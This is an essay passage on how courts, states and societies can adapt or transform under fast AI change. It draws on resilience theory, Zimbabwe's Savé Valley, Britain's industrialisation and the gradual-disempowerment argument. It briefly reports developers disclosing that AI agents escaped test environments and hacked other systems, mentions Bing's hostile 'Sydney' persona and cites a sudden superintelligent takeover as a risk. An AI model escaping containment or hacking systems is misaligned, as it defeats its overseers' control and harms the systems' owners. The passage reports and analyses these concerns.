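final gap = units added per year ÷ share closed per year = 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25

Now suppose the court can tolerate a gap of 20. With these numbers, the gap passes 20 in the eighth year. The backlog then takes up the time of the people who would redesign the procedures, some of them resign, and the court closes less of the gap each year. That adds to the backlog and makes recovery harder still.

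If AI had added only 2 units of change a year, the gap would have settled at 10, and the court would have dealt with 50 units over 25 years without serious trouble. At 5 units a year, the same 50 units arrive in ten years, and the court fails before the end. It fails because the change comes too fast, since it could have handled the same level of AI use at the slower pace.

This is called rate-induced tipping, which Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues described in 2012 in *Tipping points in open systems*, using models of the climate. They distinguished it from two more familiar kinds of tipping. In one, conditions slowly reach a level at which the old state can no longer exist, as when phosphorus builds up until a lake can't stay clear. In the other, a random disturbance such as a storm pushes the system over a threshold. Rate-induced tipping can happen without either, when the system's stable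 state shifts too fast for the system to keep up.

To survive, the court must satisfy this condition:

units added per year ÷ share closed per year < tolerance

The court's gap would stay within its tolerance if society slowed the change to below 4 units a year. The court could also close more than 25% of the gap each year, for example by letting judges revise procedures without waiting for the legislature, or raise its tolerance above 25 by keeping spare staff. Small improvements matter a great deal for an institution near its limit but hardly at all for one far from it.

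A constant pace of reform is not enough if AI accelerates. Suppose AI adds a manageable 2 units to a court's gap in the first year, and the amount it adds grows by 10% each year after that. If the court closes 20% of its gap every year, it passes its tolerance in the twelfth year, although for the first several years its managers would have had good reason to think they were coping.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real court, so the numbers only illustrate how the mechanism works. They do show why history is an uncertain guide. Societies adapted to electricity over several decades, but we can't tell from that whether they could have adapted in ten years. The calculation also shows that the case for slow diffusion is strongest where harm comes from an institution's own use of AI, because the institution largely sets the pace. The case is weaker where harm comes from claimants,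 scammers or competitors, who set their own pace and may move much closer to the speed at which capabilities improve.

### A replacement prepared in advance

Institutions can also start adapting before a problem arises. Much of the cryptography that protects online communication depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology therefore began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, although few people saw the switch as urgent because no such computer existed.

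AI then made the switch to newer cryptography urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards were not affected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, The Record reported, the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs.

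Preparation for one threat therefore helped with another that few had planned for. PHP's developers had to agree on a fix when a working attack already existed, whereas organisations that use the older cryptography can move to an existing public standard that specialists have examined for years. These organisations still have much work to do, since each has to find every device and program that contains the old algorithms.

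This was partly luck, since the models might have found weaknesses in the new standards instead. Cryptography is also unusually easy to prepare for, because engineers can state exactly what an algorithm must do, invite anyone to attack it, and run the old and new versions side by side during the change. No country keeps a second court system ready, and people would disagree about what it should do. Institutions can still make smaller preparations, such as keeping paper ballots or training benefits staff to take claims by hand.

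### Slowing or steering AI

The calculation above treats the speed of AI development as fixed, but people could build AI more slowly or differently. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a difficulty with this idea, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

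Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed a partial solution in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). After one developer reaches a dangerous capability, some time passes before many others can reproduce it cheaply. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". Only a few have the capability during this time, but people know what it is and can prepare for it specifically. Staged release, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend, lengthens the interval. Anthropic and OpenAI used such a buffer in December when they told the US government about the weaknesses first and withheld their methods.

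A short buffer may not be enough. In the court example, each year of advance notice takes 5 units off the final gap, provided the court uses the time to prepare. Six months' notice would reduce the gap from 25 to 22.5, which is still too large, and the court would need more than a year. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that frontier capabilities become publicly available within a few months at most, because other developers release comparable models that anyone can download. They conclude that governments should use the time to build defences, since a policy that relies on keeping AI scarce fails as soon as one model leaks. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when protecting existing arrangements becomes the goal.

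Some governments now have legal means to steer AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. Even if the Commission wins that argument, its powers apply to particular models and companies, which gives developers a reason to test for longer but doesn't limit the overall pace of AI development.

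The United States has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. Companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. Auditors may find problems that a company has missed. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and it has the most reason to do so when the commitments are most burdensome.

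In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But competition discourages both governments and companies from slowing down. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligence'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A developer that pauses alone loses customers, and AI still advances almost as fast because its rivals continue. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Slowing AI down noticeably would take an agreement that covered most leading developers, including those in China, and a way to check that they kept to it.

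Individual institutions have more control over their own use of AI than over other people's. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that regulators limit automated decisions in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. A court can keep AI out of its judgments for as long as its judges and the legislature wish, but it still has to deal with every claim that people write with AI and file there.

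## Transforming into a different kind of society

Some institutions may fall behind AI however quickly they revise their rules. A society transforms when people can no longer keep the old system going and replace its basic institutions with a different one. The researchers who developed this idea disagree about where adapting ends and transforming begins, so the same response to AI can count as either.

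### Where adapting ends

Walker and colleagues distinguish adaptation from transformation by whether the old variables still describe the system. They describe a stretch of grazing land by its grass, shrubs and livestock. Ranchers who clear shrubs until the grass recovers may have moved the land from one basin of attraction to another, but they have adapted, because the same three variables still describe it. By the same reasoning, chemically treating a murky lake until it turns clear is adaptation. Transformation requires something new, such as a tourist trade, so that a record of grass, shrubs and livestock would miss most of what people live on.

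Folke and colleagues, who include Walker, draw the line between adaptation and transformation earlier. They use "adaptability" for change within the current basin and "transformability" for the capacity to cross a threshold into a new path of development. By this definition, the people who cleared the lake transformed it.

The difference matters for a state funded mainly by taxes on work. Schools and hospitals help people earn more, and taxes on those earnings pay for them, so the arrangement helps sustain itself. If AI did much of the work and wages shrank, the state would need another source of income. The table describes the state by two variables, tax from wages and tax from profits, and classifies three possible responses.

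| What the state does | Walker and colleagues (2004) | Folke and colleagues (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes profits slightly more, but still lives mainly on wages | Adapting | Adapting |
| Lives mainly on taxing companies that use AI, and could not easily go back | Adapting, because the same two variables describe it | Transforming, because it has crossed a threshold |
| Owns a large share of the AI systems and pays every citizen a dividend from them | Transforming, because public ownership and the dividend are new variables | Transforming, if it could not easily go back |

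The middle row is the difficult case because Parliament would only have changed some tax rates, yet the government would no longer depend on its people's work. That loss of dependence is one reason some researchers fear that people could lose control of their institutions. The 2004 definition also depends heavily on how someone describes the state beforehand. Someone who had listed only tax from wages would treat tax from profits as a new variable and call the same change a transformation.

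Walker and colleagues admit that the boundary "can be fuzzy". Researchers have since used the word "transformation" in many other ways. In *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later*, MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues (2022) reviewed 627 publications that cited a 2006 paper by Walker and others, and concluded that the paper's definition of transformation, which also uses new variables, "has not stood the test of time". The 2010 boundary seems more useful for AI because it depends on whether a society could easily go back. But it requires evidence of a threshold, which is harder to find in a tax system than in a lake.

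### From cattle to wildlife in Zimbabwe

Walker and colleagues take their main example of transformation from south-eastern Zimbabwe, where cattle ranchers gave their land over to wildlife. *Savé Valley Conservancy* (Lindsey, du Toit and colleagues, 2009) describes in detail the largest step, in which ranches covering 3,442 square kilometres became a single wildlife area.

The ranchers gave up cattle during the drought of 1991–92, the worst on record in the area. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Private Conservancies in Zimbabwe* (2000) also gives this date. Walker and colleagues instead date the drought that triggered the change to the early 1980s. Rainfall was also low for years after Zimbabwe's independence in 1980.

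Cattle ranching was already in trouble by then. It had relied on subsidies, cheap loans and tax concessions, which the government reduced after independence, while the European Community set strict conditions for importing beef. Ranchers had also based the size of their herds on average rainfall. These herds were far too large in dry years, and over decades the soil eroded and poorer grasses took over. The drought then forced ranchers to sell their animals at very low prices. Like a lake that slowly fills with phosphorus, the land had lost much of its ability to recover before the drought began.

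The main new variable was income from wildlife. A 1975 law had given landowners the right to profit from wildlife on their land, and two ranches in the valley had begun to experiment with doing so. In June 1991, before the worst of the drought, 18 ranchers signed a constitution for the conservancy. The Beit Trust, a charity, paid for a fence around the whole area on condition that members took down the fences between their ranches and helped pay for new animals. A rancher's income now depended on the number of tourists and hunters, and on herds that roamed across everyone's land.

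Some members had hoped to keep cattle alongside the wildlife. But the conservancy needed buffalo to attract hunters, and buffalo carry foot-and-mouth disease. The veterinary authorities allowed buffalo in only if the ranchers removed all remaining cattle and built a double fence. The ranchers finished this in March 1995, after which returning to cattle would have been expensive.

Much stayed the same. The soil was still poor, the rain unreliable, and each rancher still owned a ranch. Around 2000, white Zimbabweans owned 41% of the conservancy, white foreign investors 54% and the government 5%. Crowded communal land lay just outside the fence.

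This unequal ownership, a legacy of colonial rule, left the new system vulnerable. When the opposition seriously challenged the ruling party between 1998 and 2000, the party made white-owned land a central political issue. By December 2002, farmers had fully or partly settled eight ranches, which made up a third of the conservancy. They or others removed about 80 kilometres of the double fence, and poachers used some of the wire for snares. Walker and colleagues describe Zimbabwe as a case in which higher-level regimes "dragged back" a successful transformation. That is true, but the ranchers had changed only how they used the land, and the government attacked their ownership of it.

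The new farmers suffered too. Between 2000 and 2007, wild animals killed at least 40 people in or near the conservancy. Innocent Jazi, a farmer in the district, once lost almost 16 cattle and 26 goats to lions in one day, according to Global Press Journal's *For Farmers and Wildlife in Zimbabwe's Conservation Areas, a Fraught Coexistence*.

### Britain's industrialisation

Britain's industrial revolution is the most important historical test because transformative AI is measured against it. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

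Allen argues that the delay in wage gains was part of how the economy grew. New machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners invested much of those profits, and wages rose in line with output only after investment had met the needs of the new technology. Other economic historians blame accidents such as bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs that kept food expensive.

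Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds a smaller gap between output and wages. Crafts recalculates the growth in output per worker as 39% and reports that Allen's wage series rose by 18%. Crafts also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. In Allen's figures it drops from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while in Crafts's it rises to 60%. The difference comes mainly from the prices used to adjust wages for inflation. Goods such as cotton cloth became cheaper much faster than the things workers bought, so wages grew more when measured against the prices of what the country produced than against the cost of living. In Crafts's figures, factory owners gained mostly at the expense of landowners.

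In both accounts, living standards rose more slowly than output, and the averages hide much larger losses. Machine spinning at first made handloom weavers prosperous by supplying cheap yarn, and their number grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. It then fell to 43,000 by 1850 as power looms replaced them. A weaver's weekly earnings fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 in 1830. Farm labourers lost winter earnings to threshing machines and rioted from 1830 to 1832. The period of slow wage growth that Allen describes lasted sixty years, so many people who lived through the change died before wages caught up.

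Britain's political institutions changed in stages. Parliament extended the vote to more middle-class men in 1832, to many working men in towns in 1867 and to many in the countryside in 1884. Women gained the vote on equal terms with men only in 1928. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and provided for inspectors to enforce the ban, and an act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799, lifted the ban in 1824 and gave unions secure legal status in 1871.

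Wages began to catch up around 1840, well before most working men could vote, so the wider franchise can't have started the rise, though it may have helped sustain it. The factory laws also brought improvements that wages don't measure, such as shorter hours for children in mills.

Whether Britain's industrialization was adaptation or transformation depends on the scale. The economy transformed, because steam power and factory work were new variables and there was no easy way back. Handloom weavers lost their whole way of life. Parliament adapted, since it passed each reform as an ordinary law and went on meeting as before. But its electorate grew from a small minority of men to all adults, which greatly changed whom it answered to, and no single act marks the point at which it became a different kind of parliament. A long series of adaptations can therefore look like a transformation a century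 later.

Britain also had a long time to adapt. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only about 13% of workers. Crafts concludes that Britain is not an example of fast, labour-saving technology badly hurting workers' share of income. It is therefore weak evidence that AI will cut that share. It is also weak evidence that institutions could cope with faster change, because British institutions took decades to protect people from slow change.

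### Deliberate and forced transformation

A transformation is deliberate when the people involved start it, and forced when outside conditions leave them no other option. The handloom weavers' transformation was forced. The Savé ranchers' was somewhere in between, because they formed the conservancy before the drought but agreed to remove all the cattle only during it. Folke and colleagues call such crises "windows of opportunity" for new arrangements. The ranchers could use the drought this way because they already had a legal right to the wildlife, some experience with it, a signed agreement and a funder, while the weavers had nothing comparable to move to.

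Even a well-prepared transformation usually involves a gap between when the old system stops earning money and when the new one starts. For several years, the ranchers had no cattle to sell and too few wild animals to attract many tourists. Safari hunting kept them in business, and they later borrowed US$1 million to buy more animals.

We can estimate the size of this gap for the state that lives on taxes from work. Suppose wage taxes pay for 60 of every 100 units it spends, and fall by 6 units a year until they are gone. If a new source of revenue starts growing by 6 units a year at the same moment, the state never runs short. If the new source starts three years late, the state is 6 units short in the first year, 12 in the second and 18 in each of the next eight, and it closes the gap only in year thirteen. The total is easy to calculate:

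total shortfall = years of delay × yearly revenue to replace = 3 × 60 = 180 units

The total shortfall equals almost two years of all government spending. If wage tax revenue fell faster and the new revenue grew at the same faster rate, the total would stay the same but occur over fewer years. A deliberate transformation costs less mainly because it starts earlier.

Starting early has drawbacks too. People may invest in a new system they turn out not to need, and those who benefit from the old one will resist. Subsidies can also hide the need for change, as they did for Zimbabwe's ranchers. Walker and colleagues see a lasting tension between protecting an arrangement people value and building the capacity to replace it. They think plentiful and varied natural resources and built assets probably help with both.

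People can at least discuss a transformation before they need it. In northern Wisconsin, local residents and scientists worked out four possible futures for their lake district. In one, the district became a theme-park region, and in another, its population fell and Native American tribes led the recovery. The exercise started a lively local debate about whether residents could or should steer the changes. A country could do the same for a future in which few people earn wages, and do it while wage taxes can still pay for whatever it chooses.

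### How small changes can preserve larger systems

A society can transform one part at a time. Folke and colleagues argue that transformation at small scales makes systems at larger scales more resilient. One reason is that replacing a failing part can protect the whole. If a failing tax system threatens a country's schools, pensions and courts, replacing it may allow the rest to continue. Another reason is that small experiments do less damage when they fail. If one town tries a new way of paying for its services and gets it wrong, the rest of the country can help it recover and avoid the same mistake.

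The Savé ranches fit this picture fairly well. Each gave up its fences and cattle, and the valley as a whole became better able to survive drought. Grazing animals could walk to wherever rain had fallen, and income from visitors depended less on rainfall than income from beef had.

Folke and colleagues apply the argument to the whole planet. Human civilisations developed in the relatively stable climate of the last 10,000 years, and keeping that climate will probably require profound social change. People would have to transform parts of society to preserve the larger system that society depends on.

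Success at a small scale can also cause harm at a larger one. *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, a textbook that reprints the 2010 paper, describes the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Victoria, Australia. Farmers there adapted so well to world markets that the area produces a quarter of the state's export earnings. But clearing trees and irrigating fields raised the water table and brought salt to the surface, which now threatens the farms. Something similar might happen if firms replace junior staff with AI. Each firm would save money, but the profession would train fewer of the experts they will all need.

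There is little evidence for the general claim. MathisonSlee and colleagues found that researchers often mention links between scales but seldom analyse them. Only six of the papers in their review focused directly on how such links affect a system's cycle of growth, collapse and renewal. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a small transformation helps the larger system.

### What has to survive, and who decides

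Whether a society has adapted or transformed depends on what people regard as its identity. In *Is resilience a normative concept?*, Thorén and Olsson (2017) show that changing which property a system must keep to count as resilient can reverse the verdict without changing any facts. A coastal community driven inland by floods has collapsed if its identity is living in that place, but has adapted if its identity is the ties between its members. The Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe, have lost much of their reindeer pasture, so their resilience is low if being Sámi means herding. It is high if being Sámi means speaking the language, which governments now recognise and more people are learning.

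Industrial Britain was resilient if its identity lay in Parliament and the common law, but not if it lay in villages where weavers worked at home and set their own hours.

The usual reply is to state in advance what is supposed to last, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend with their phrase "of what, to what". Whether it lasted is then a question of fact. Thorén and Olsson accept that resilience itself is a descriptive concept, but point out that science can't settle what matters most about a society. Someone still has to choose, but stating the choice in advance makes it visible and stops a government from deciding afterwards that whatever survived was what mattered.

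The word "untenable" in Walker and colleagues' definition also involves a judgement. Commercial beef ranching in the Savé Valley seems to have become untenable only in the sense that, without subsidies, it could not earn the returns its owners wanted. Cattle could still live there, and by 2006 the settlers on the seized ranches kept almost 10,000 of them. Shangani, a ranch in another part of Zimbabwe, still runs cattle among wild animals, according to Daily Maverick's *The science of sharing land* (2026). Neither example proves the ranchers wrong, because the settlers were mostly farming to feed themselves, and Shangani belongs to the wealthy Oppenheimer family and also serves as an ecological laboratory.

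People who call the present welfare state untenable would be clearer if they said what keeping it would cost and who would have to pay. If AI lowers wages but raises profits, there is still income to tax. They may mean that the money is gone, which would limit any government, or only that governments are unwilling or unable to tax those who now have it.

The most serious objection is that those with power usually choose what to preserve and who must change. The Arctic Council's *Arctic Resilience Report* of 2016 includes "when necessary transform" in its definition of resilience. Thorén and Olsson note that Sámi herders could read this as advice not to fight for their pastures. The same report treats the people of Kiruna, a Swedish mining town, as resilient because they were willing to move to make way for the mine. Its critics replied that such cases could equally be seen as the collapse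 and subordination of communities.

The political theorist Mark Neocleous, cited in *The contribution of a complex systems-based approach to progressive social resilience*, goes further and argues that resilience is by definition "against resistance", because it asks people to endure pressures that they might otherwise oppose. *Resilience as the policing of critique* likewise argues that talk of resilience disarms older forms of social criticism. *Why resilience is unappealing to social science* attributes part of the problem to ecological ideas, such as self-organisation and function, that fit poorly with how social scientists think. People decided to install power looms and to dig the mine at Kiruna, whereas a lake turns murky without any decision by its parts.

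This criticism is strongest against people who use "resilient" as praise. It is weaker against Walker and colleagues, who say that resilience is not always good and that groups within a society may want different outcomes. Their framework can also account for resistance, since people who fight to keep their pastures are trying to make a system harder to change. But it has no rule for deciding whose preferred outcome should count.

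British history shows why such a rule matters. Until 1846, Parliament kept tariffs on imported grain, known as the Corn Laws, which raised the price of bread and supported landowners' incomes. Landowners dominated Parliament, and most of the people who spent much of their wages on bread could not vote. Economic historians disagree about how much the tariffs held back real wages, and Allen suspects that their effect was incidental. But Parliament chose to protect landowners from the change for decades and did not protect the weavers.

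In the Savé Valley, negotiators later proposed that a trust for the neighbouring communities receive at least 10% of a new company that would control the wildlife. As part-owners, those communities would have earned money from the animals and had a reason to protect them. A state that relied on income from AI would face a similar choice between giving its citizens shares and paying them a grant that a later government could cut.

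## Gradual loss of human control over institutions

A state that relied on taxes on AI companies instead of taxes on wages would lose a financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence in a similar way over the economy, the state and culture at once, through many separate decisions to replace them with AI. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

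The argument has four main premises. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, consumers and soldiers. AI can remove that need. Competition rewards firms and governments that replace people. When people lose influence over one system, such as the economy, they find it harder to keep influence over the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently, and in the worst case might not survive.

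### Explicit and implicit control

People keep institutions working for them in two ways. Explicit control is deliberate, as when people vote, strike, sue or boycott a company. Implicit control comes from an institution's reliance on human work and thought, and it operates even when nobody tries to use it. A hospital that treated its nurses badly enough would lose them and have to close wards, even if no nurse ever complained. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control is more important and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

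Implicit control also supports explicit control. A strike works only because the employer needs the strikers. A government that ignored an election result would need officials, soldiers and taxpayers to cooperate. If AI could do their work, elections could look the same as before, but a government that lost would find it easier to stay in power.

People can hand tasks to AI without losing control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), they keep meaningful agency as long as they can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI works, even if they don't supervise every action. Suppose a tax office lets software assess every return. Taxpayers keep their influence if they can appeal to an official who can overrule the software, and if parliament can have it replaced. They lose that influence if the official approves whatever the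 software decides because nobody in the office still knows how to work out a tax bill.

### How the economy, the state and culture could drift

People influence what the economy produces by spending their income. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because an employer wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work, most of the money would by default go to whoever owned or controlled the AI, and firms would produce what those buyers wanted.

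This could leave people richer or poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and people earn 60 of them by working. After AI takes over most jobs, the economy produces 1,000 units, and people receive 100 from the remaining jobs, shares and benefits. They have more than before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say over what the economy does.

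In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is large. Data centres and automated factories need land and energy, as people do. If competition for these doubled the price of what people buy, the 100 units would buy less than the original 60 did:

purchasing power compared with before = (100 ÷ 60) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83

People could then afford 17% less in an economy ten times larger. The early signs might also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task.

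One limit on state power is that soldiers and police may refuse orders. A government that tells its police to fire on a crowd relies on officers who may have relatives in that crowd, so it can't do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits. Autonomous weapons would remove the risk of refusal, and AI surveillance could help the government prevent protests. In the relative version of this outcome, crime is low, public services are efficient and elections continue, but politicians depend on AI to draft the laws and explain what they mean. In the absolute version, rulers treat the public as a nuisance to manage.

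Officials could bring about the milder version of this loss of control without ill will. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skill to contest those decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. They still vote, but important decisions are made outside the electoral process.

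Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them. A doctrine that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their communities fail, which limits the harm it can do. AI could weaken this limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

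Sydney still depended on people finding it interesting. Social media feeds do too, and there is better evidence that they affect opinion. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved their political attitudes towards conservative positions, and the shift lasted after they switched back to a chronological feed. Software can therefore influence opinion in a direction that users did not choose, but this is far from a culture that no longer needs people.

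### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers became more responsive because they relied on their subjects. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. They give oil states as the opposite case. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need to tax its citizens, who then take less part in politics, and it can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

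Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Much of the earlier research found that authoritarian countries with more oil became democracies less often. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons prove little, because countries with and without oil may differ in other lasting ways. An autocracy may also depend on oil because its rulers have prevented other industries from growing. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to undermine democracy.

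Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced effect from about 1980. They attribute the difference to the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of oil profits that had gone in large part to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. AI profits would make a government less dependent on its citizens only if the government could tax or own that money, and in many countries the profits may go to companies abroad instead.

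Even the later finding concerns whether autocracies become democracies. It doesn't show that a windfall turns a democracy into an autocracy, which is the greater worry in countries that already hold free elections. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But oil tests the premise only partly, because an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, whereas AI might replace them as well as the taxpayers.

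People who do not work are another test of the premise that governments look after people because they need their labour. Governments spend heavily on children, which fits the premise because children are future workers. Pensioners are harder to explain, because most will never work again, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their benefits. Pensioners vote, they have working relatives, and workers expect to grow old themselves. Explicit control, such as voting, and ordinary sympathy can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who have reason to defend the system, and nobody knows whether the protection would last if almost nobody's labour were needed.

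Dependence on people doesn't guarantee that they are treated well either. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and Britain's factories needed workers throughout the decades when wages lagged behind output. Being useful gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work, fight or pay. It seems best to treat dependence as one of several supports for human influence, along with votes, law and moral concern. This makes the argument less certain than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but the problem is still serious, because losing one support leaves human influence more reliant on the rest.

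### Are employers already replacing people?

US figures from late 2026 suggest a weak market for office workers but no general loss of jobs. HRD America reported that in November unemployment was 4.0%, hiring stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios reported on the same month, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and lists AI as a possible cause.

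Layoffs do seem to be the smaller part. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Even if all of them were white-collar jobs that nobody refilled, they would account for only about a seventh of the 1.5 million. Goldman also estimates that data centre projects have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, so AI is also creating some jobs.

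None of these figures can show how many people AI has replaced. The unemployment rate does not count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a warehouse job. The white-collar gap depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued, and high interest rates or earlier overhiring could explain part of it. Companies choose what to blame for a layoff, and investors may prefer to hear about AI rather than falling sales. Layoff figures also exclude vacancies that firms leave unfilled because they use AI instead.

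The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, bears more directly on the argument. But the steady 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from data they consulted in 2024, so it predates most of the recent growth in AI use. A fall would also be hard to interpret, since higher rents or stronger monopolies can lower the share without any automation. And the share could stay stable while income shifts from millions of office workers to a few very highly paid engineers.

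Employment figures also don't measure human influence, which is the subject of the argument. A bank could keep all its staff while software made every lending decision, or halve its staff while the remaining half kept full authority. Researchers have proposed more direct measures of influence. The jobs figures alone support only the claim that AI may be reducing the hiring of office workers, not that American institutions as a whole need people less than they did.

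### Does competition force the change?

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace people with AI because their rivals will. A company that waits for a manager to approve each purchase will lose business to one whose AI decides at once. AI systems can also work without rest, and a firm can copy them for the cost of the computing. Governments tax and regulate human work much more heavily than AI, which adds to AI's advantage. Expectations can also start the process early. If students believe AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and firms that can't find accountants will have more reason to buy the AI.

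Similar pressures apply to governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, observe that a country's power used to depend on its wealth and population. They expect AI agents to make population matter less by "turning capital into labor", so that power comes to depend on how capable a country's AI is and how many advanced chips it has. A government that kept slow human decision-makers for the public's sake might then fall behind a rival that did not.

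Firms that replace people too soon can also suffer competitively, as the case of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows. Chin and colleagues recount that Klarna's AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month in 2024. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far, and it began hiring again.

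Klarna reversed course because people still handled difficult cases better than its AI assistant did. It would not have had this reason if the assistant had been better. The episode is good evidence that managers can misjudge what AI can do, but it is only weak evidence against the claim about AI that does the job better than people.

AI can also replace people in a subtler way, while they stay in their roles. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone, even as the teams' work drifts away from what people would have valued on their own. Such teams would spread, and so would the drift. According to the paper, deferring to AI is not in itself a problem, but it becomes one if it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to judgements that are not really their own.

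Rules that bind all competitors can remove much of the pressure to replace people with AI. An airline doesn't lose business by paying for two pilots if every other airline has to do the same. Such a rule is much harder to make for rival armies or for companies in different countries. Competition is therefore a strong reason to expect replacement where no common authority exists, but a weaker one inside a country with a working legislature.

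### Does the loss spread from one system to another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and public opinion can influence one another harmfully as easily as helpfully, even though people often expect governments to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain governments. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could lobby and advertise in the same way, and their growing wealth would give them more to spend.

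But if the links are neutral, a recovery can spread through them too. Voters who still control a parliament could tax AI companies and use the money to support independent newspapers, which would help those voters keep control. To rule this out, Kulveit and colleagues have to show that the incentives in all three systems favour replacing people, so this premise depends heavily on the one about competition. They also warn that using the state to rescue the economy makes people more dependent on the state.

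Failures can also spread without any change in incentives. According to figures that Chin and colleagues cite, by late 2025 three companies accounted for 88% of the language model services that businesses bought for use in their own software. One supplier's mistake could therefore affect banks, newspapers and ministries on the same day.

### Many small harms and one shock

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which institutions may run smoothly while people lose their say. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to disaster, in which the institutions themselves weaken and collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this "accumulative" risk, in contrast to "decisive" risk, such as a superintelligent system suddenly taking over. In the accumulative case, AI causes many smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience, until a single event triggers a collapse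 from which it can't recover.

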